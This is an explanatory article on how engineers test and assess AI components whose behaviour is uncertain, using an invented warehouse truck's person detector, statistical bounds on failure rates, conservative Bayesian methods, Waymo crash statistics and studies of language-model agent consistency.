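# Engineering decisions under uncertainty about the behaviour of AI components

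## What makes an AI component harder to predict than ordinary software?

An AI component is a part of a larger system that learns its behaviour from data, while the other parts follow rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include an image classifier in a vehicle and a language model that drafts replies for a help desk. Engineers who use such a component face the usual decisions about how to design around its failures, how much to test it and whether to release it. They know less than usual when making these decisions, because nobody can tell by inspecting a trained model how it will act in a new situation. Behavioural uncertainty is what engineers do not know about how a component will act in use. The subject draws on safety engineering for methods of finding dangers and arguing that a system is acceptable, and on statistics and decision theory.

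### A warehouse truck

Suppose a driverless truck carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. It drives at up to 2 metres per second and must stop for anyone in its path. A camera on the front takes ten pictures a second. A person detector, which is an image classifier, gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and a conventional brake controller stops the truck whenever the score reaches 0.5. The truck and all the numbers about it, here and later, are invented.

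The detector is the AI component, and the system is the whole truck with its brakes, its controller and the rules for people who work near it. A requirement states what the system or one of its parts must do, for instance that the truck stops before it reaches a person. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the truck rolling towards someone without braking. A demand is one occasion on which a function is needed, which for the truck is one encounter with a person. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function fails on a randomly chosen demand. Missing a person in one picture is not yet a failure on demand, because the next picture comes a tenth of a second later.

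The operating domain is the stated conditions in which the system has to work. For the truck, these are an indoor floor, working lamps and adults on foot. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. This shift can occur within the operating domain. If the developers took all their pictures in summer, the pictures won't show the padded coats and hoods people wear in cold weather. People dressed this way are still within the domain, because its stated conditions don't restrict clothing.

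Engineers also separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variation that no amount of knowledge would remove, such as which person steps out and when. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so evidence could reduce it. For example, engineers may not know whether the detector recognises someone with a roll of carpet on one shoulder, but a morning of trials would go far towards settling it. The US National Academies' research agenda *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends dividing a classifier's error rate into these two kinds. One rough check is the learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data. If the curve is still climbing, more data will help. The line between the two kinds can shift with the system's design. A camera cannot see round a corner, so who stands there is aleatory for the truck as built,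 but a second camera on the ceiling would let the system find out.

### From a written requirement to a tested line of code

In conventional safety engineering, engineers identify hazards and estimate their risk, derive written requirements from them, build to those requirements and check the result against them. For software, the checks include analysing the code and tracing each requirement to the lines that implement it and each line back to a requirement.

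The truck's speed limiter must keep the truck to 1 metre per second or less when its load is above 800 kilograms. A programmer writes a comparison and a new speed limit, perhaps two lines of code in all. A tester tries 799, 800 and 801 kilograms. Three tests are very few, but there is good reason to trust them for other loads, because anyone who reads the code can see that every load above 800 kilograms takes the same branch.

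The person detector's requirement, "detect every person", is hard to make exact. Defining a person by two legs fails for someone behind a pallet, and defining a person by upright posture fails for someone who kneels to lift a box. The National Academies describe the same difficulty in specifying that an image contains a car, and conclude that a set of training examples replaces the written functional specification. Such a specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible picture. Safety then depends on the assumption that a picture that lies, loosely speaking, between two training pictures should get an answer between theirs, which is called smoothness.

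With a trained network, engineers also lose the link from requirement to implementation. The network has a great many numerical parameters, and no reviewer can point to the ones that handle kneeling people. Cabrera, Schooling and colleagues (2024), in *The Systems Engineering Approach in Times of Large Language Models*, call this "intellectual debt", a term they take from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. Engineers know that the component solves the problem, but often not why it gives a particular output. The way AI developers work adds to the difficulty. Systems engineering begins with requirements and ends with a valid system, while AI developers tend to try ideas and evaluate the results, so a team may have a detector that performs well before anyone has written down what it must do.

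Engineers can still test an AI component, but each test supports a weaker conclusion than it would for ordinary software. Someone who wants the classifier to fail can flip its output by making very small changes to a picture. On RobustBench, a standard benchmark for resistance to such changes, the best accuracy was still not much above 70 percent when the National Academies reported. This result weakens the smoothness assumption. If two almost identical pictures can get opposite answers, a correct answer on one is weak evidence about the other, and engineers can't check a branch in the code instead. The figure does not estimate how often the truck would miss someone on an ordinary day, because a warehouse has few attackers. Mathematical proofs can show that some small changes won't affect the output, but they cover narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks.

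Learned components also fail in ways that an overall test score can hide. Training that minimises average error tends to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. It can also lead a component to rely on the wrong feature. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background. Similarly, if a warehouse truck's person detector is trained where all staff wear reflective vests, it might learn to detect the vests. It would then pass every test with that warehouse's staff but miss a visitor without a vest.

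### Six questions about one component

"Unpredictable" can describe several different problems, and engineers need to know which one they have. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give six questions for finding how a machine's output can fail the people or parts that depend on it. They wrote the questions for teams of people and machines, using an air traffic control tool as their worked example, but they fit the truck with little adjustment.

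| Property | Question | On the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable is an acceptable output for an input from a given distribution? | The detector finds 99 of 100 people in the aisles and 90 of 100 in the loading bay, where low sun comes in. |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs have a lasting pattern? | Most of the people it misses are kneeling. |
| Variability | How constant is the output when the same input comes again? | A version that carries information over from earlier pictures scores one picture differently after an empty aisle than after a crowded one. |
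| Stability | How far does the output move when the input changes a little? | A lamp flickers, the score drops from 0.52 to 0.48, and the brake command disappears. |
| Uncertainty | How does the component handle inputs of unequal confidence, and how does it report confidence in its output? | The brake controller receives a bare "person" or "clear", the same with a dusty lens as with a clean one. |
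| Robustness | Does performance fall off gradually near or just outside the edge of the operating domain? | Half the lamps fail. Either the detector loses a few distant people, or it loses nearly everyone. |

Accuracy and bias are the easiest to confuse. Larwood and colleagues recommend breaking accuracy down by subgroup and by place of use, which often reveals a bias. A component can average 99 percent accuracy and still overlook almost every kneeling person if few people kneel. That would matter a great deal for the truck, because someone kneeling in an aisle is slow to get out of the way.

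Stability and robustness are also closely related. Stability concerns the effect of a small change in the input anywhere in the domain, while robustness concerns what happens towards the domain's edge. Instability also occurs outside AI. For example, a light that turns green when some quantity is above 50 percent and red otherwise will flip back and forth if the quantity fluctuates slightly around 50. Hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for switching on and off, fixes this. The truck's engineers could do the same and cancel a brake command only when the score falls below 0.3. That would prevent flickering from small fluctuations, but it would not help with a picture whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.1 because of a change nobody can see. The engineers have no way to list such pictures in advance.

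### Random output and unpredictable output

Randomness of output and unpredictability are separate properties, and a component can have either without the other. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, and people often blame the unpredictability of AI on this, but randomness alone does not make a component unpredictable.

The truck's detector is deterministic, so the same picture always gets the same score, but the engineers cannot tell what score a new picture will get until they run it. A different detector might miss a person in any given picture with probability 0.1, purely by chance and independently of every other picture. If it gets ten pictures of the same person over one second, the chance that it misses all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A deterministic detector might fail on only one person in a hundred, but if that person is kneeling and still, the ten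 pictures are nearly the same and it is likely to miss all ten. It is ten times better than the random detector on single pictures but far worse over an encounter. The uncertainty about the random detector is aleatory and its size is known, while the uncertainty about the deterministic one is epistemic.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task. They compare two models with equal accuracy, one that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and one that fails on different tasks each time. They prefer the first because engineers can debug it or keep it away from the tasks it cannot do. This advantage depends on engineers having found the failures. Until then, fixed failures offer no such protection, and scattered failures may be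 safer in a system that gets several tries.

### Measurements on language-model agents

Language-model agents can be unpredictable in both ways at once. Several groups have measured how much the agents' behaviour changes when the task stays the same in substance.

The simplest test of an agent's predictability is to give it the same task repeatedly. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation came from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, similarity in the order of tools was 0.87. Agreement in the details passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates, was 0.69, and it fell to 0.52 on deliberately vague requests. Variation in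 these details did not predict whether a run succeeded, so much of it was harmless. Variation in the choice and order of tools did predict success, with correctness at 90.2 percent where the sequences were most alike and 61.2 percent where they were least alike. The study has a single author, few tasks and models that are no longer new, so the overall pattern deserves more weight than the exact figures.

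Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found similar results with more runs. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each, and each question required combining facts from several passages. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs. When a model followed at most two different sequences on a question, 82 to 87 percent of its answers were correct, compared with 41 to 65 percent when it followed four or more. Part of that gap arises because harder questions lead to both more errors and more varied sequences. With difficulty held constant, the association shrank, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it disappeared.

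Mehta's more useful result for an engineer is about errors that repeat. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four models, 61 percent of errors were on questions where it acted consistently. For Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent, the share was 25 percent. The 61 percent may be somewhat high, because about 30 percent of the consistent answers marked wrong on hard questions were right but spelled differently. A team that runs a model ten times and sees the same behaviour each time has learned that the behaviour is repeatable, which is some evidence that it is correct but far from proof.

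Rewording a task tests stability, in the sense of the six questions. In a small pilot from *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents left to direct their own work in public-service settings, Llama-3.1-8B produced a piece of work in 53 percent of runs with the original instruction. That rose to between 80 and 100 percent when the experimenters reworded the instruction without changing its meaning. Each rewording had only about ten runs, all on a small, older model, and the study's main findings held under every rewording, so the pilot illustrates the effect but does not establish its size.

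Rabanser and colleagues provide the broadest measurements. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that must browse the web and handle files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used the 26 airline tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each model did every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, they set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness in the choice of words. Some variation remains at that setting because of rounding in parallel arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. They also had another model rewrite every task five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations.

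Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes scores for outcome consistency and robustness to rewording. Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs on a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Robustness to rewording is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. The published scores range from 0.55 to 0.87 for outcome consistency and from 0.76 to 0.96 for robustness to rewording. The least accurate model, at 16.7 percent, has a consistency of 0.80 because failing a task every time also counts as consistent.

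Rabanser and colleagues report that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Part of the contrast arises because reliability scores start high and have less room to rise. In the Princeton results, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. As a share of the distance from the lowest score to a perfect one, the spread is 76 percent for accuracy and 58 percent for reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less. Comparing the entries with the lowest and highest overall reliability supports the finding more strongly, because the more reliable models are much better at judging their own work but only a little steadier in doing it. The part of the score that compares an agent's stated confidence with its results rises from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency rises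 only from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94.

The newest models in the set are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that more capable models vary more because they have more ways to reach a solution. If so, engineers cannot count on the next model to be more consistent. The evidence is narrow, however, because it comes from two benchmarks, each run with a single arrangement of tools and instructions. The paper also notes that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

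### Ordinary software surprises its makers too

Ordinary software can also be hard to predict. Any large program accepts more combinations of inputs than anyone can test, its parts interact in ways its developers did not foresee, and its errors can lie dormant for years. *AI Engineering* (Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya, 2019), a set of recommendations from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that an AI system is still a software system and that established engineering practice still applies to it. But it describes some familiar concerns as "exaggerated" in AI systems, meaning greater than in other software: uncertainty in components and their output, uneven rates of change, data management, and ambiguity in testing.

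Many of the problems listed above are exaggerated forms of ones found in conventional software. Learned perception has higher error rates than most conventional code, a larger untested space, and output that can be more sensitive to small changes. Randomness is also a difference of degree, since conventional programs can have it too.

The stronger argument that AI components differ in kind from ordinary software is that their failures are harder to trace and correct. When the speed limiter fails, an engineer can find the faulty line, identify the requirement it breaks, and work out what else a correction will affect. When the detector misses a kneeling worker, there is no faulty line to find, so the engineers collect more pictures of kneeling people and retrain it. Retraining may change how the detector responds to people who are standing, so earlier test results become less reliable evidence.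 Sceptics fairly point out that in practice nobody can trace requirements to code in an old program whose developers have left, either. But with enough time and money, people could rebuild that link, whereas no known method can recover a readable rule from a large network's parameters at a cost an engineering project could afford.

Classical reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. That definition needs a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an open-ended language-model agent currently has none of these. It may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it may encounter web pages and instructions that no designer listed. This difference from ordinary software is serious, but it comes from the breadth of the agent's job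 rather than from learning as such. The truck's detector is as opaque as any other network, yet its engineers can supply all three. A failure is an encounter in which the truck does not stop in time, the demands are encounters with people, and the operating domain bounds the conditions. The engineers must still estimate the probability of failure on demand from trials, and they need some reason to think that the estimate will hold when people start wearing coats.

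## How much can testing show before a decision is made?

Before release, engineers can put the truck through staged encounters and count how often it fails to stop. Suppose they stage *n* encounters and the truck stops in time in all of them. If the encounters are independent and the true probability of failure on demand is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* makes a long clean run unlikely, so the engineers can solve for the value at which its chance drops to 5 percent:

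(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *p*, that of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. Statisticians call the solution a 95 percent upper bound. The truck needs 299 encounters without a failure to support a bound of 0.01, and 2,995 to support 0.001. If it fails once, it needs 473 and about 4,700 encounters respectively.

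The 95 percent describes the method of testing. A truck that fails on one encounter in a hundred would get through 299 encounters without failing about one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that this truck has a failure rate below 0.01. That probability also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the trial.

Suppose the truck meets 200 people a day. At 0.001 per encounter, it would fail to stop about once every five days. Few warehouses would accept that rate, even though not every failure would hurt someone. One failure in ten years is one in 730,000 encounters, and the engineers would need about 2.2 million encounters without a failure to support that figure. At 100 staged encounters a day, the trial would last 60 years.

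### Very low failure rates

By the same arithmetic, systems such as aircraft controls need far more testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement of at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

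Extrapolating from earlier versions of a program can still require impractically long testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rates measured after each repair and uses it to predict the latest version's rate. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the fitted line, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last one. Faster testing helps only where a system gets inputs rarely and each test is quick. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years, but control software typically gets ten or more inputs a second.

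Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, after examining a wider range of arguments. Before software goes into use, engineers may argue that it is dependable by citing statistical tests, reliability growth models, redundant designs or a record of good engineering practice. Each kind of argument ran into limits as requirements became stricter. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude.

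People often cite the paper for a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny having set one, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. In response to arguments like theirs, they write, some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, while others defend certifying software without a demonstration because one is infeasible. They reply that probabilities are the natural way to express doubt, and that it is useful to find out how little confidence the evidence supports. In their view, good practice is mainly evidence that software may have no faults, and reveals little about the failure rate if it has some. Such evidence is of little use for the truck's detector, because its engineers already know that it makes mistakes.

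Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, did the sum for driverless cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer needs a number of miles without a death equal to

*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million.

To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers, a developer would need about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20 percent requires observing 96 of them. At the human rate, that would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are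 much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

### Using what engineers already believe

These calculations leave out anything the engineers knew before the first test, which Bayesian inference lets them include. They state a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible value of *p*, and the test results turn it into a posterior. But few people can justify a complete prior, and the choice matters a great deal when a trial has no failures. Under a flat prior, which treats all values of *p* as equally likely, the truck needs about 3,000 clean encounters before the engineers can be 95 percent sure that *p* is below 0.001. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who claim no prior knowledge, about 1,900 are enough. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability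 of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that relying on such assumptions risks "dangerously unsound reasoning".

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied to driverless cars, requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as 90 percent confidence that *p* is at most some small value. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method searches all of them for the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion, and the assessor claims only that conclusion.

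In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) considered an expert who makes such a claim but is not certain of it. Suppose that, before any tests, the truck's expert is 99 percent sure that *p* is at most 0.0001. In the worst case, *p* is exactly 0.0001 if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure at the next encounter is about 0.0101. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent of doubt. After a thousand encounters without a failure, the worst case falls to about 0.0001, because a very bad truck would have failed long before.

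The driverless-car work focuses on how sure an assessor may be that a required rate has been met. Say the truck must achieve 0.001, and its engineers are 90 percent sure from the design and earlier trials that it achieves 0.0001. The most pessimistic prior then has just two points. It puts the 90 percent at exactly 0.0001, and the other 10 percent only just above 0.001, where a truck that misses its requirement is hardest to expose. After *n* clean encounters, the odds that the truck meets its requirement are

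(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ.

Odds of 19 to 1 equal a probability of 95 percent, and the truck reaches them after 830 clean encounters instead of 2,995. With the same 90 percent confidence before testing that a driverless car has a tenth of the human death rate, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would fall to 76 million.

The reduction in testing depends on the engineers being 90 percent sure beforehand. If they are only 50 percent sure, they need 3,270 clean encounters, more than the simple bound requires. If they are 95 percent sure, they need no tests at all, so the basis for their confidence needs examining. A failure also increases the testing required. After one, the engineers must state a minimum value for *p*, because otherwise the most pessimistic prior places their 90 percent at zero, which a single failure rules out. With a minimum of 0.00001, the truck would need about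 5,400 encounters with one failure among them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that even conservative Bayesian studies, which use prior knowledge, have identified circumstances in which road testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the desired reliability.

### Representative encounters and an unchanged detector

All these results assume that the trial resembles real use and that the component stays the same. AI components put both assumptions under strain.

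Suppose 2 percent of the people the truck meets are kneeling. The truck fails on one in ten kneeling people and one in 10,000 of the others, so its overall probability of failure is about 0.0021. If everyone in the trial stands, the truck has a 74 percent chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. The engineers would then claim an upper bound of 0.001, less than half the true value. If 2 percent of the people in the trial were kneeling, more than 99 percent of such trials would include at least one failure.

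Even a representative trial covers only one mix of encounters. If 6 percent of people kneel during a stocktake, the same detector fails about three times as often. Engineers can test kneeling people separately and recalculate for a new mix, but they can't do this for groups they haven't thought of. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, distinguishes sound data, which are legitimate examples of the input, from complete data, which cover all of it. Complete data are much harder to get, and even finding the gaps can be very difficult.

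The encounters also have to be independent. If 30 colleagues each walk past the truck 100 times in the same clothes, the trial has 3,000 encounters but may provide little more information than 30. For 30 encounters without a failure, the bound is 0.095. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites recent work that doesn't assume independence, but no calculation can supply information about people who never took part.

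The count of clean encounters applies only to one version of the detector. Suppose that version fails at encounter 1,800 and the engineers retrain it with more pictures of kneeling people. Retraining can also change how the detector responds to everyone else, so on a strict reading the count goes back to zero. The National Academies treat a retrained model as a new version that developers must evaluate again, and they describe components that keep learning in use as "particularly vexing" to test.

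Frequent updates therefore limit what a trial can show. A team that stages 100 encounters a day and retrains every 30 days never has more than 3,000 encounters with one version. With this method, it cannot support a bound below 0.001 unless some evidence carries over between versions, and the team would have to justify using that evidence separately.

### Simulation and searches for failures

In simulation, a computer can render millions of encounters overnight, including some too dangerous to stage. Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but they add that other doubts then matter more. These include whether the test harness, which feeds inputs to the software, is trustworthy and whether the test oracle, which checks whether each result is correct, makes mistakes. For the truck, engineers would also have to show that the detector responds to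 a rendered person as it does to a real one.

What the simulator leaves out also limits what simulated testing can show. Suppose it omits dust on the lens, and the lens is dusty in 0.5 percent of real encounters. The truck could pass any number of simulated encounters and still fail in every dusty one, so simulation alone can't show that it fails in less than 0.5 percent of real encounters.

Simulation is more useful for finding out what a system does in a particular situation. Researchers at Waymo, a robotaxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in the drivers' place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Because the study covered only crashes that humans had, it doesn't show how often the software would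 cause a crash that a human would have avoided.

Engineers can also search for failures by varying pose, clothing and light until the detector misses someone. A search may find in a day a failure that would not appear in 3,000 ordinary encounters, and each discovery gives the engineers something to fix. But the proportion of failures in a search doesn't measure the failure rate in real use, because the engineers chose difficult cases. Suppose 500 of 1,000 staged encounters involve kneeling people, and the truck fails on 50 of those and no others. The raw failure rate is 5 percent, but weighting the kneeling cases by their 2 percent share of real encounters reduces it to 0.2 percent. This correction requires knowing how often each condition occurs, and nobody knows that for a particular fold in a jacket under a flickering lamp. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because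 the detector may be good or the search may have been poor.

### What 271 million driverless miles can support

By 2015, Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, with trained drivers ready to take over. Kalra and Paddock judged that this was too few miles to draw any conclusion about injuries or deaths. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The company must report its crashes to the US road safety regulator, and it compares them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas.

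| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent lower |

The last row represents about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo has an interest in these results, but it publishes the data behind them, and independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion by another method. For *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the incident reports up to the end of 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers (95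 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). Their judgements are subjective, and the mileage comes from Waymo.

Ample data show that Waymo's cars, averaged over several years and many software versions, have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets. Part of the difference arises because the cars often have nobody inside to be hurt. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver would be harder to beat. The figures exclude freeways, where Waymo paused its service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites, and they come from cities that get little snow.

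Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. The total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a 2026 report on tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck them. After one fatal crash in that distance, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is 1.75 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and after two it is 2.3. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in about 2.2 per 100 million miles, so one more fatal crash could change the result of the comparison, whoever caused it. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report them separately.

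Small subgroups raise the same difficulty. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists up to 2024 was 1.19 times the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69.

The totals also show little about the newest software, because Waymo pools its releases to keep the sample large. Suppose a new version has driven 10 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and Waymo's past rate implies about 7, so it would be obvious if the new version were only as safe as human drivers. But human drivers would have only about two serious-injury crashes, and a version no better than them would still have a 12 percent chance of having none. Waymo therefore bases each release decision on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, and uses the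 crash data afterwards to check whether that process worked.

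## How do a component's errors become risk in the whole system?

Crash counts such as Waymo's cover whole vehicles, and developers get them only after release. Before that, they usually have a score for the AI component alone, such as the share of images it classifies correctly. Two components with the same score can cause very different numbers of accidents, because the harm depends on when the errors occur and how the rest of the system responds.

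### Missed pictures and collisions

Suppose the truck's detector misses the person in 5 percent of pictures. It gets three pictures of each person before the truck must start braking, so three misses in a row mean a collision. If misses are independent, the chance of a collision in one encounter is 0.05³, or 0.000125. If misses persist, so that the detector sees a person either in every picture or in none, the chance is 0.05. In a warehouse with 20,000 encounters a year, independent misses would cause 2.5 collisions a year and persistent misses 1,000. A test on single pictures would measure a 95 percent detection rate in both cases.

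If the engineers halve the truck's speed, the detector gets six pictures over the same distance. The chance of a collision then falls to 0.05⁶ if misses are independent, or about 0.000000016 (one collision in 3,200 years), but stays at 0.05 if misses are persistent. A slower truck also needs less room to brake, which would allow more pictures, but these wouldn't help with someone the detector never sees. In that case, the slower truck would still hit people with only a quarter of the kinetic energy, so the harm would fall even though the number of collisions did not.

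Most real detectors probably lie somewhere between these extremes. In every row of this table, the detector misses 5 percent of pictures.

| Pattern of misses | Collisions a year, three pictures | Collisions a year, six pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All misses are independent | 2.5 | 0.0003 |
| After a miss, the detector misses the next picture half the time | 250 | 31 |
| The detector never sees one person in 200, and its other misses are independent | 102 | 100 |
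| Every miss lasts for the whole encounter | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the third row, nine in ten misses are independent, but the remaining tenth cause nearly all the collisions. Halving the speed prevents two of the 102 collisions. To find out which row describes their truck, the engineers have to record whole encounters and measure how long each run of misses lasts.

The pattern of misses also determines which repairs are worth making. The National Academies describe the accuracy target for a learned component as a trade-off between the cost of data, the resulting error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. Suppose the truck's target is one collision in a million encounters. If misses are independent, a detector that misses 1 percent of pictures meets the target with three pictures, and one that misses 10 percent meets it with six. The engineers can then either cut the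 detector's miss rate to a tenth or halve the truck's speed so that it takes twice as many pictures. If misses persist from one picture to the next, slowing down doesn't help, and they need a better detector or a different view of the person. When a vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies recommend slowing down and moving closer, or turning up the headlights at night, both of which give the system a different picture from the last one.

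In Lab Manager, George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania contrasts machine learning, where people may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, with safety-critical systems, where engineers would like errors of 10⁻⁹. The size of this gap depends on what each figure measures. If the truck's 95 percent detector gets six pictures per encounter, it fails in about 10⁻⁸ of encounters when its misses are independent, but in 5 percent when a miss on the first picture persists through all six.

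### From detection scores to behaviour on the road

Some errors also matter more than others depending on where they occur. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) points out that a self-driving car must detect a vehicle that affects its planned path, but missing another vehicle may make no difference. Ordinary detection scores count both misses equally.

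Several newer scores give more weight to dangerous objects. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also accounts for detection time. Its safety score can be higher even when recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, is lower. In one set of results, a recall of 0.50 corresponded to a safety score of 0.47, and a recall of 0.35 corresponded to a score of 0.58. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors in perceiving objects and lanes, and uses models of accident severity. Both papers caution that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle, because the scores assess only perception.

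A moving vehicle operates in a closed loop, because its speed and position determine what its camera records next, which in turn determines how it moves. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates how errors propagate through this loop. In its example, a car drives along a row of cells towards a stretch of pavement. If a pedestrian is on the pavement, the car must stop in the cell just before it. If the pavement is empty or has some other object on it, the car must not stop.

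The calculation starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. Out of 15 pedestrians, the example classifier reports 10 as "pedestrian", two as "object" and three as "empty". At each step, the controller changes the car's speed by at most one unit, depending on the latest report. The matrix and the controller define a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. A program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the car meets its requirement.

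The car stopped for pedestrians more reliably when its speed limit was lower, because it had more chances to recover from a wrong report. However, with a top speed of 10 units, the car did slightly better starting at 10 than at 9. From 10 it has to slow down at every step to stop in time, and the controller slows down for an object as well as for a pedestrian. The car therefore succeeds if its first nine reports are either "pedestrian" or "object" and its last is "pedestrian", with probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.089. (The paper misprints this as 0.895.) A single report of "empty" makes the attempt fail, but mistaking the pedestrian for an object matters only at the last step.

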